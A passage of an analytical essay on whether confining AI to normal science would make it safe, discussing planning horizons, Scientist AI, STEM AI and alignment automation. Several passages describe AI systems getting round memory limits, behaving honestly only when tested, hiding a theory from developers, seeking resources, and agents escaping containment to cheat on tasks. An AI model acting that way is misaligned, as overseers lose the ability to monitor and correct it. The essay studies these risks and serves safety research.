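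Experiments also cost money. If the errors in repeated experiments are independent, the physicist should pay up to about 40 times as much for the better experiment as for the weaker one. If the errors all come from the same faulty thermometer, repeating the weaker experiment hardly helps, and the better one is worth even more. A planner comparing real experiments also has to forecast prices, staff time and deliveries, so its model has to extend beyond the laboratory. If it is also allowed to raise money, it has a reason to seek more, whatever it is studying.

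Then there are setbacks. Suppose that a project has 20 steps and that each has a 95% chance of going as planned. The chance that they all do is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If the system can recover from nine out of ten setbacks, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Developers who reward finished projects will therefore tend to get systems that are good at recovering from setbacks. Some setbacks come from people, such as when governments cut CERN's budget. To predict these, a system has to model what people will do.

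The physicist's framework stays the same in all these examples. What grows is the part of the world that the planner has to predict.

### Red cars and blue cars

The argument also depends on this planning ability carrying over to other domains. Yudkowsky compared this to driving. A system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue cars, or nearly able to, even if it never does, because the two tasks need almost the same skills. He thought that planning research and planning in the rest of the world were similarly close. One of his main reasons was that natural selection favoured people who could make stone tools and outwit each other, and their descendants turned out to be able to do nuclear physics.

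Ngo interpreted the human case differently. Evolution shaped people to survive and gain power, and hardly at all to do science, so he expected an AI system as good as Einstein at science to be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also argued that abilities which always occur together in people may occur separately in AI. For example, an agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might become very good at interpreting the data but lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, because its training had not rewarded long-term memory. It might also fail to develop a model of itself.

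Yudkowsky agreed that limiting an AI system's attention span was a sensible precaution, but he doubted such limits would hold. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had learned with an attention span of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. If an agent trained on three-day projects extended its span by the same factor, it could work for a month. He also warned that a system can get round a limit on its memory if anything it reads depends on what happened earlier.

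Moreno and colleagues designed their agents to do this. A coordinating agent gives each stage of the analysis to a separate agent with its own limited context, and each stage ends with a written document. No agent working on a single stage has to remember the whole analysis. Limiting how long each agent can stay on a task would therefore do little to shorten the group's horizon.

Ngo argued more broadly that a system can have a little ability to reason about its effects on the world without having a lot. He thought good science needs much less of this ability than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the abilities it depended on, and gave the example that making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a million.

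Existing AI systems give each of them some support. AlphaFold2 is extremely good at a hard scientific task but can't plan, so scientific ability doesn't always come with the ability to plan. But the particle-physics agents ran on Claude Code, a general programming assistant not built specially for colliders. The difference may lie in the tasks. Protein prediction has one kind of input and one kind of output, while a series of experiments raises many different subproblems. Yudkowsky argued that training tends to find methods that work across such subproblems before it finds a separate solution for each.

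He is probably right that systems able to run whole series of experiments could also run other complicated projects. It is less certain that they would be equally good at dealing with people trying to stop them. A general assistant has presumably also learned from a lot of physics text, so its success in physics does not come only from skills learned in programming.

In the Alignment Newsletter (2022), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah predicted that the rules of thumb in AI systems would gradually become less shallow until they amounted to planning. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, developers should see systems that plan a little before they see any that plan very well.

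### Would the outcomes be its own?

A system may be able to plan without pursuing any outcome unprompted. Soares argued in 2023 that success at long tasks and "wanting" things are nearly the same fact. He used "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In an example he took from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

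Soares thinks a system that changed its target after every setback would never finish a long project. This seems right, and it applies to the 20-step project. He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained the system to pursue.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares was conflating two senses of "want". A system that is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most *X*?" may be equally good at answering it about *Y*, in which case the person asking chooses the goal. If you connect the system to tools, it may get around obstacles, but only to achieve what you asked for. Christiano said that arguments about AI risk also need the premise that people cannot control or test what the system wants.

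The program that chooses experiments on caloric steers towards an outcome, but its user chooses that outcome. Someone could give it two hypotheses about magnetism instead, and it would rank experiments on those in the same way. Christiano did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things in Soares's sense. He thought the likely cause was not their ability to do long tasks but training that rewards a system in a wide variety of situations, which could lead it to pursue the reward itself.

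Soares's point about surprising results does not refute Christiano, because a person can ask the question again after every result. Another participant in the discussion described how training might work for a six-month project. A reviewer would rate how promising each hour of the system's work seemed for the final goal. At 40 hours a week, that makes about 1,000 ratings, none of which depends on how the project turns out. The system would learn to take steps the reviewer approves of, and the reviewer would supply the long-term aim.

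This would probably be easier in normal science than in a paradigm change. A reviewer who has learned from the same exemplars can often tell whether a calibration or a calculation is sensible. In 1773, by contrast, many competent chemists would have rated Lavoisier's interest in air poorly. Even in normal science, reviewers would reject some good steps because they looked odd, and training a system to please them could teach it to make bad steps look good.

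Yudkowsky thought it made little difference whether a system carried out its plans or only described them. A plan that people follow has the same effects as one that a machine follows, and someone can turn a planner into an agent by connecting its output to the controls. Shah agreed in the Alignment Newsletter that planning of this kind is a major danger, but only if it is aimed at a bad goal. He thought it quite possible that developers would get a good enough goal without much effort.

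Tests of existing models bear on whether they pursue consistent goals at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when you average over many attempts, and variance is the scatter between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is

variance/(bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but its incoherence is 1.

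Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with model size in some experiments and fell in others, so making models larger is unlikely to remove it. They suggest that future AI may sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

This is some evidence against the idea that capable systems automatically acquire stable aims. However, something can be biased without having a goal. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads two grams too high is perfectly coherent by this measure. The measure also covers only errors, and a system that can reliably finish a year of research must behave consistently in at least some respects.

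A system running a long series of experiments would therefore almost certainly steer towards outcomes. Whether it would also pursue outcomes of its own depends on how developers train it and does not follow from the other premises.

### Bounded goals and bounded means

People who call normal science bounded usually mean that its goals are bounded. A goal such as measuring a constant to within 1% determines when the work is finished, but doesn't limit what the scientist may do to get there. A chess program's means of beating a grandmaster are bounded because it can only output legal moves, but a person with the same goal might secretly consult a chess program.

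Some goals that look bounded also give a planner a reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose the physicist can repeat her better experiment, and the errors in each run are independent. After one result she is 90% sure of the explanation. A second result that agrees makes her about 98.8% sure, and a third about 99.9%. A system told to be as sure as possible could always use another experiment and the money to pay for it, while a system told to stop at 99% would need neither after the third result.

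A stopping point does not prevent an AI from taking shortcuts to reach it, though. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents given a specified test in July had gone outside its limits.

A system's means can also be limited even if its goal is open-ended. "Find interesting theorems" has no natural end, but a system that can only send proofs to a checking program has few ways to pursue it. Some proposals limit the means by design, such as "Scientist AI", which would explain observations without acting on the world. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, since every output has some effect once people read it. But a system that can only produce proofs still has much less influence than one with a laboratory and a budget.

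The table applies the four questions about boundedness to six kinds of research. The framework is normally fixed in the first five, but their plans have to cover very different amounts of the world. A rule that only required the framework to stay fixed would allow all five, including those that require predicting what people will do, and would forbid the sixth, which can sometimes be done with only pen and paper.

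| Kind of research | Is the framework fixed? | Is success specified? | How long is the horizon? | Are the means limited? | What the plan has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes: every step must be valid | Hours to years | Yes: valid inferences | Mathematical statements |
| Analysing archived data | Yes | Mostly: a measurement and its uncertainty | Up to several years | Mostly: existing data and computing | Data, programs and reviewers' standards |
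| A single bench experiment | Yes | Mostly: a result that separates the hypotheses | Days or weeks | Partly: the apparatus and materials at hand | The apparatus |
| A long series of experiments | Usually | Partly: later questions depend on earlier results | Months or years | Partly: a budget and staff | Apparatus, costs, suppliers and colleagues |
| Building a large instrument | Yes | Partly: a target, but a changing design | Decades | Barely | Governments, firms and thousands of staff |
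| Inventing a new framework | No | Barely: a few conditions it must meet | Unknown | Often: pen and paper | Ideas at first, and other scientists later |

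## Could AI confined to normal science transform the world?

Giving an AI system only well-specified problems can reduce how much of the world it has to plan for. This restriction would give up too much if solving such problems never changed much. Predicting protein shapes is the best-known problem of this kind that an AI system has solved, so this section starts with its results.

### A puzzle with a score

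In experiments beginning in the 1950s, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that some proteins, once unfolded in a test tube, fold up again by themselves. A protein's sequence of amino acids therefore seemed to determine its shape. This gave biologists good reason to think they could learn to predict the shape from the sequence, which made the problem, in Kuhn's terms, a puzzle with an assured solution.

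They also had a test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Competitors see only the sequences. One of the main scores is

(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈)/4

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, and the others use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If a prediction for a chain of 100 amino acids gets 60, 85, 95 and 100 of them within these limits, it scores 85.

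DeepMind's program AlphaFold came first in the 2018 round of CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures. In 2020 AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, when the organisers considered about 90 comparable to an experiment. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand times the number it had learned from. That year biologists used AlphaFold's predictions to help model most of the scaffold of the nuclear pore, the large gateway into a cell's nucleus. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

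Jeannot writes that AlphaFold transformed molecular biology within months. This is fair for the study of protein structure, but medicine has changed much less. A biologist can't tell from a predicted shape alone what the protein does in a living cell, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict. A drug company that knows the shape still has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, then test whether the molecule is safe and helps patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, often because they don't work well enough or are toxic. AlphaFold therefore hasn't resolved Kuhn's doubt about curing cancer.

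### A century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate, which would choose experiments and direct robots or people to run them. Such a system would do far more than AlphaFold, which he called a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

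He argued that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also seem to have been possible years earlier. He did not expect a hundredfold increase, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

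Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, agrees that rare breakthroughs account for most progress. But in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) he predicted that AI would be "a country of yes-men on servers". He had been an excellent student, good at guessing what an examiner wanted, and was shocked to find he was a mediocre researcher who could not question what he had learned. He thinks AI developers are training their systems to be the same kind of student. In an interview for *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (Nolan, 2025), he said that asking the question is the hard part of science and that the answer is often obvious afterwards.

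Part of Wolf's case is out of date. He wrote that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. Then in 2026 OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture about points in a plane. But Wolf also predicted that AI would soon find some very elegant proofs, and said he would not count them as paradigm shifts because people would still have set the questions. The evidence so far mostly supports him on that.

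### Was CRISPR a paradigm change?

Both men cite CRISPR, a gene-editing method that Wolf calls a paradigm shift. They say biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took 25 years for anyone to see that it could edit genes.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than Amodei suggests that great discoveries are already possible and need only someone clever to make them. In 1987 Japanese researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium, but did not know what they were for. Biologists did not suggest that the repeats were part of an immune system until 2005, and an experiment confirmed it in 2007. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed that one of the system's enzymes could be directed to cut DNA at a chosen place. The delay between understanding the system and seeing its use was about five years.

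CRISPR is also a poor example of a paradigm change. Biologists could already edit genes, but they had to design a new protein for each target. With CRISPR, they needed only a new short piece of RNA, which is much cheaper to make. They did not have to change their ideas about genes, RNA or enzymes. Most of the other discoveries on Amodei's list are similar.

| Discovery | What it let people do | Did it replace a broad framework? |
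|---|---|---|
| CRISPR | Cut DNA cheaply at a chosen place | No |
| Genome sequencing | Read an organism's whole DNA | No |
| Optogenetics | Make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it | No |
| mRNA vaccines | Design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence | No |
| CAR-T therapy | Reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer | No |
| Germ theory | Explain infectious diseases by microbes | Yes |

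A new tool can reorganise the work of a small speciality, and Kuhn might have called some of the discoveries in the table revolutions within their specialities. But a rule that protected only the broad frameworks of biology would have allowed all of them except germ theory. Wolf's objection about asking questions applies to these discoveries too, since someone had to see that a bacterial enzyme would be a good tool for cutting DNA.

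How much the restriction would slow progress also depends on how often normal science has to wait for a new paradigm. Suppose AI does normal science ten times as fast as people, while people keep changing paradigms at the old rate. The table gives the time needed for progress that would otherwise take a century.

| Share of progress that comes from paradigm changes | Years needed if normal science never has to wait | Years needed if it always has to wait |
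|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 19 |
| 50% | 18 | 55 |
| 90% | 53 | 91 |

Nobody knows which row or column is closest to the truth, and the answer probably differs between fields. In biology the wait may be short. CRISPR, sequencing and mRNA vaccines depend on the account of genes that biologists worked out in the 1950s and 1960s, and biologists show no sign of running out of uses for it. Fundamental physics may be closer to the right-hand column, though Amodei thinks particle physicists mainly lack data, which AI could not supply without a bigger collider.

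### Can measured improvements in AI sustain themselves?

Normal science could have its largest effects in AI development, because better AI can help build the next AI. Much of the work is making known methods more efficient and measuring the results. Researchers at the leading companies already give their own models a growing share of this work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay the same. In their model this happens if

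*r* × *s* × *c* > 1

where *r* is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster, *s* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

They put *r* at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index *c* is about 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

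There is little direct evidence on *s*. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic had said that using Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each one added

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

and seven points would not even double research effort. The fourfold figure is also probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

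This is reasonable evidence that progress was not self-sustaining over that period as a whole, but weaker evidence about the present, because an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

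Progress from using AI to improve AI could also stop early. Suppose that training a model has two steps that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth, with AI helping most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources. They think AI agents may be less good at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings, perhaps because they lack "taste".

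An AI system confined to normal science might produce successors that were extraordinary at mathematics and programming but much less useful in messier work. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system trying only to raise a benchmark score could stumble on a much better way of learning. Planck similarly introduced energy quanta when he was only trying to justify a formula for radiation.

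### Alignment research

Faster AI development makes it more urgent to know whether AI can also speed up alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, each measured by existing benchmarks. These included deception, flattering the user, and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve the benchmark scores without making the model much less capable.

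The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to longer conversations that tested the model's behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results. For deception, their best method beat the ideas of experienced researchers.

This is impressive normal science, but people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Experienced researchers may be most useful for those decisions, which the experiment did not test. The benchmarks could also miss the most dangerous cases. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave honestly on a test of deception but not elsewhere. The additional tests reduce this worry but don't remove it.

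Many alignment researchers say their field has no paradigm yet. Kuhn thought that before a science has its first paradigm, rival schools disagree about which facts matter, and each has to start again from the foundations. Alignment researchers similarly disagree about whether the main danger is a system with long-term aims of its own, and about whether experiments on today's models say much about later ones. If the field has no shared framework, developers can't confine an AI system to working within one. They could still confine it to the part of the field where researchers agree on a test, as Chen and colleagues did.

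In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. In empirical research, people can run an experiment and look at the result. In conceptual research, they have to judge answers mainly by argument, on questions such as which future systems would be dangerous and what evidence would show that one was safe. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating the empirical work, and thinks doing so could help people automate the conceptual work safely later.

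Empirical and conceptual work on alignment are hard to keep apart for long, because someone has to decide what an experiment on a present model implies about a more capable one. Faster empirical work would still help, since it could produce results that all the rival schools had to explain, and some fields have acquired their first paradigm that way. But if the unsolved part of alignment is mainly conceptual, AI confined to making measurable improvements would speed up AI development more than AI safety work.

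### More papers on fewer topics

Using AI may also change which problems scientists collectively study. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower.

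Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, treats this as an early sign of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while scientists become less able to ask new kinds of questions. AI works best where data is plentiful, which is usually where the current paradigm is strongest. His best example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1849. Farr believed that bad air caused the disease, and he found that people on low ground were more likely to die. The pattern was real, but low ground was also closer to the polluted Thames. A program trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak without arriving at the idea of a microbe in the water.

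However, preventing cholera did not require a new theory of disease. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared districts of London where two companies supplied water to neighbouring houses. One company drew its water from a dirtier stretch of the river. In the first weeks of the epidemic, its customers suffered 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37 among the other company's customers. Snow needed death records like Farr's, with an added column for the water company. He suspected that something living in the water was to blame, but a city could have acted on his figures without accepting that explanation. Like BACON, a program trained on Farr's records is limited to the columns people give it, but a system that could request new data would not be.

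The 5% figure is also open to doubt. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that used AI, and measured how far apart papers were by comparing their texts. Papers that mention neural networks will look somewhat alike even if their subjects differ. AI may also attract scientists whose topics were already narrow and rich in data, in which case AI did not cause the difference. The study goes back to 1980, so most of the methods it covers are older than today's language models.

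Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found little change since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some words became much more common, and "delve" rose and then fell, but most other trends in scientific writing continued. To measure the diversity of topics, the researchers picked pairs of papers at random and compared their vocabularies. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began well before 2022. Most of an apparent decline in the health and life sciences disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

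The two studies can both be right. If a fifth of papers use AI, only one random pair in 25 will consist of two such papers. If those pairs are 5% closer together than others, the average distance falls by 0.2%. Bekkerman and colleagues could easily miss such a small narrowing among the longer trends, although it would grow as more scientists used AI.

Their title is also broader than their evidence, because they measured scientists' writing rather than their discoveries. AlphaFold2 could have changed how every structural biologist works without changing the number of sections in a paper. Language models had also been widely available for only three years by the end of 2025, so the data would not yet include research that takes longer than that to plan and carry out.

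## Would confining AI to normal science make it safe?

Biology could probably advance a long way without a new framework, so confining AI to normal science might not hinder the field much. It is less clear how much safety the restriction would provide. AI safety researchers have proposed several similar limits, but each limits something other than the framework.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of advanced AI usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. He thought AI could instead develop as a growing collection of services, each doing a given task, such as translating a document, with limited resources and time.

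Research can be divided in the same way. To develop a better battery, for example, one service could search the literature, another could propose materials, and a third could predict how they behave. A fourth could write instructions for the laboratory, and people would choose between the results. Together the services could do a great deal of research, including research on AI, without any of them needing a long-term aim.

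### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, included a proposal called STEM AI in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). A developer would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect the model's internal workings to check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

Confining a model to normal science is meant to keep it ignorant of people, because a model that knows nothing about what people believe would find it hard to deceive them. But a lot of science is about people, including most of medicine. Scientific papers also reveal a lot about their authors, such as whom they disagree with and who funds them. A developer would have to remove all this information or accept that the model will learn from it.

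### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that an AI system poses the danger they fear only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only answer questions.

One of its two components, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain a set of observations. It gives each theory a probability rather than settling on one. The probability is higher if the theory makes the observations likely and lower if the theory takes longer to write down. Each extra bit of length halves the theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

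The inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. Given a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, it estimates

P(*Y*|*X*) = Σ P(*Y*|*X*, *T*) P(*T*|*X*)

where *T* is a theory, all the probabilities take the observations into account, and the sum covers every theory. Suppose that two theories explain the evidence about a drug equally well, and that the drug is harmful according to one and safe according to the other. The right answer is a 50% chance of harm. An ordinary neural network might arbitrarily settle on one theory and give a confident answer. There are far too many theories to add up one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. It would keep no memory from one question to the next.

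Scientist AI would also separate what people say from what is true. If a chemist wrote in 1770 that metals contain phlogiston, the system would record that he wrote it and treat whether he was right as a separate question. Its training would reward it for explaining the chemist's statement, not for imitating him.

Bengio and his colleagues claim that these predictions can be used to design experiments without a goal-seeking agent. A program would propose an experiment, pick a theory at random, weighted by its probability, and use the inference machine to predict the result if that theory were true. After many repetitions, a network could learn to estimate how much each experiment would narrow down the theories. A second network would then propose experiments, favouring the more informative ones, and people would carry them out. The two caloric experiments yield 0.53 and 0.03 bits, so if the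 second network chose between them in proportion to those figures, it would propose the better one about 95% of the time.

A system that chooses experiments only for their information could still cause trouble, because it might gain information by tampering with the source of that information. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests excluding such experiments and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is modelling.

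The claim is convincing for single experiments. It is less convincing for a long series of experiments with budgets and setbacks, because either people would have to do the planning or someone would have to write a program that repeatedly consulted the system. That program could be an agent even if the system was not.

### Progress up to late 2026

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Its main result so far is a mathematical argument that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They require that training never reward the system for what happens after people use its answers. They also propose a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the system predicts that giving it would be too likely to cause harm. To get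 past the guardrail and cause the kind of harm they consider, a system would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way. They prove that, under their assumptions,

probability that training produces a dangerous system ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems among possible systems with similar training scores, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

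Nobody has measured *C* or *R*, and the arguments that they are small are mostly informal. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 answers that understate the danger, and each answer has a one in ten chance of doing so. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 occur is 1 in 10²⁰. If they all come from a single misunderstanding of what counts as harm, the chance is one in ten. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude misuse, agents that use the system as a component, and groups of such systems that interact.

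The researchers also don't yet have a finished method for separating claims from facts in the training data. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system. The safety argument therefore applies to a design that nobody has yet shown to work at full scale.

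### What each proposal limits

Scientist AI limits the system's agency but not how new its theories can be. LawZero's *Research* describes understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope", and Bengio and colleagues say the system would not have to accept the current scientific consensus. They want it to consider every theory scientists have already proposed, but only so that it does not overlook any. A Scientist AI in 1900, for example, would have been free to suggest that energy comes in quanta.

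It would also be free to model people. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio's proposal does not explicitly define the scope of the world model, so the model may include people's social and mental lives.

| Proposal | What it limits | Could the AI propose a new framework? | Could it model people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Each task's resources and time | Yes, if someone set that task | Yes, if the task required it |
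| STEM AI | Subject matter | Yes, within science and mathematics | Ideally not |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | Yes | Probably |
| Normal science only | The framework | No | Yes |

### What a fixed framework would protect

One argument for also fixing the framework is that people could check the AI's work using concepts they already share. An engineer can check a new magnet design with Maxwell's equations, however the AI arrived at it. Understanding a new framework takes much longer. Physicists took about eleven years to widely acknowledge that Planck's formula required new foundations. An AI system that produced one such formula a year would have produced ten more by then.

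However, shared concepts don't make everything in normal science easy to follow. Biologists can compare the protein shapes AlphaFold2 predicts with experimental results, but they cannot follow how the network reached its predictions.

A fixed framework might also keep an AI's goals stable by preventing ontology shifts, which are changes in the basic categories in which a mind or a theory describes the world. Peter de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) that if an agent's goal uses the old categories, the goal's meaning may be unclear in the new ones.

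Suppose a chemist in 1770 tells an AI system to remove the phlogiston that patients breathe into the air of a sealed hospital ward. The system then discovers Lavoisier's chemistry, in which phlogiston does not exist. Patients use up oxygen and breathe out carbon dioxide, so the old goal could now mean replacing the oxygen, removing the carbon dioxide, or both. If the system only removed the carbon dioxide, the patients would suffocate.

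De Blanc proposed a way to translate such goals. The agent matches each state of the world in its new model with a mixture of states in the old one that behave as similarly as possible. It then gives the new state the average value of that mixture:

*U*(*s*) = Σ P(*o*|*s*) *U*(*o*)

where *s* is the new state, *o* is an old state, P(*o*|*s*) is the share of *o* in the mixture, and *U* is the value of a state. Suppose that clean air was worth 10 and foul air 0. Air without carbon dioxide or enough oxygen passes some old tests for clean air and fails others. If the best match is 60% clean and 40% foul, its value is 6, so the system would rate a deadly ward as better than average.

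An AI that kept the old chemistry would avoid this mistake. But accepted chemistry and physics do not define the concepts that matter most for safety, such as "person", "harm" and "consent". An AI could therefore change what it counted as a patient without changing any of its chemistry. A system without goals would have no goal to translate, but its guardrail would still depend on what it counted as harm.

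### Harm without a new paradigm

Known science is enough to do enormous damage. The chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered the nerve agent tabun in 1936 while looking for insecticides. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that normally steers drug designs away from toxicity and changed it to look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules. The team did not make any of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The program had only searched a predefined space of molecules, guided by a score, much as it did when looking for medicines.

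AI companies' safety rules also treat this kind of harm as serious. In September 2026, Anthropic had one threshold for AI that could help make known chemical and biological weapons and another for AI that could help make novel ones. Anthropic said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

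A novel weapon can also be developed without a new paradigm. Someone could design a new toxin using accepted biochemistry, just as biologists developed CRISPR without changing their ideas about genes. So a rule confining AI to normal science would still let it help with both kinds of weapon.

Cyberattacks are similar. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. In the 2025 version of that framework, a model reached this level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Finding such a flaw can be very difficult, but it is puzzle-solving of the kind Feyerabend attributed to safe-breakers, because it does not require new computer science and the attacker can test whether the attack works.

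A supporter of the restriction could reply that it is meant to stop AI systems from pursuing their own goals, and that companies can deal with misuse separately. OpenAI, for example, limited who could use Astra's full cyber abilities. Handling the two problems separately is reasonable, but the same abilities would also help a system that acquired a harmful goal. Restricting the subjects an agent works on also does not restrict the means it uses. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses agents that escaped their containment in 2026 to cheat on assigned tasks.

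### Enforcing the limit

A developer could try to confine an AI to normal science by giving it only problems that seem solvable within the current paradigm. But nobody can be sure of that in advance. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit looked like an ordinary problem in Newtonian mechanics, and explaining it took general relativity.

The developer could instead forbid the AI to propose new frameworks. An AI that had worked out general relativity could comply by reporting only that Mercury's orbit needs a correction of 43 arcseconds per century. The developer might search the network for a hidden theory, but current methods could not reliably rule one out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly says that such methods may detect deception but cannot show that it is absent.

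Preventing the AI from considering other frameworks could make its answers worse. In the earlier calculation with made-up numbers, the evidence from Mercury left general relativity twice as likely as Newton's theory with unseen matter near the sun. An AI that considered both theories would give the unseen matter a probability of one in three. If it were not allowed to consider relativity, it would be certain that the matter was there. Scientist AI considers many theories partly to avoid such overconfidence, which would be especially dangerous in a guardrail.

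A more practical rule would let the AI notice that the accepted theories were failing but require it to stop and tell people. The developer would have to decide when it should stop. In the molecular biologists' meetings, an AI that stopped at every surprise would have stopped at more than half of the results. If it had followed up the same surprises the biologists did and stopped only when one recurred, it would still have stopped at about a fifth of the results, even though none of the biologists' explanations required a new framework.

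Most stops would therefore be false alarms, though people could deal with many of them quickly. Real anomalies would cause longer delays. Astronomers took 56 years to explain Mercury's orbit, and under this rule an AI could not have helped them find the new theory.

### Joining the parts

Limited services can form an agent if someone combines them. A user could ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The combined system would have a goal, a memory and a way to act, although the Scientist AI alone has none of these. Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using a second Scientist AI as a guardrail.

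In the battery example, a company could add a service that decides which of the others to use next, and give it a budget. The company would have good reason to, because coordinating services is slow work for people. The particle-physics agents already work somewhat like this.

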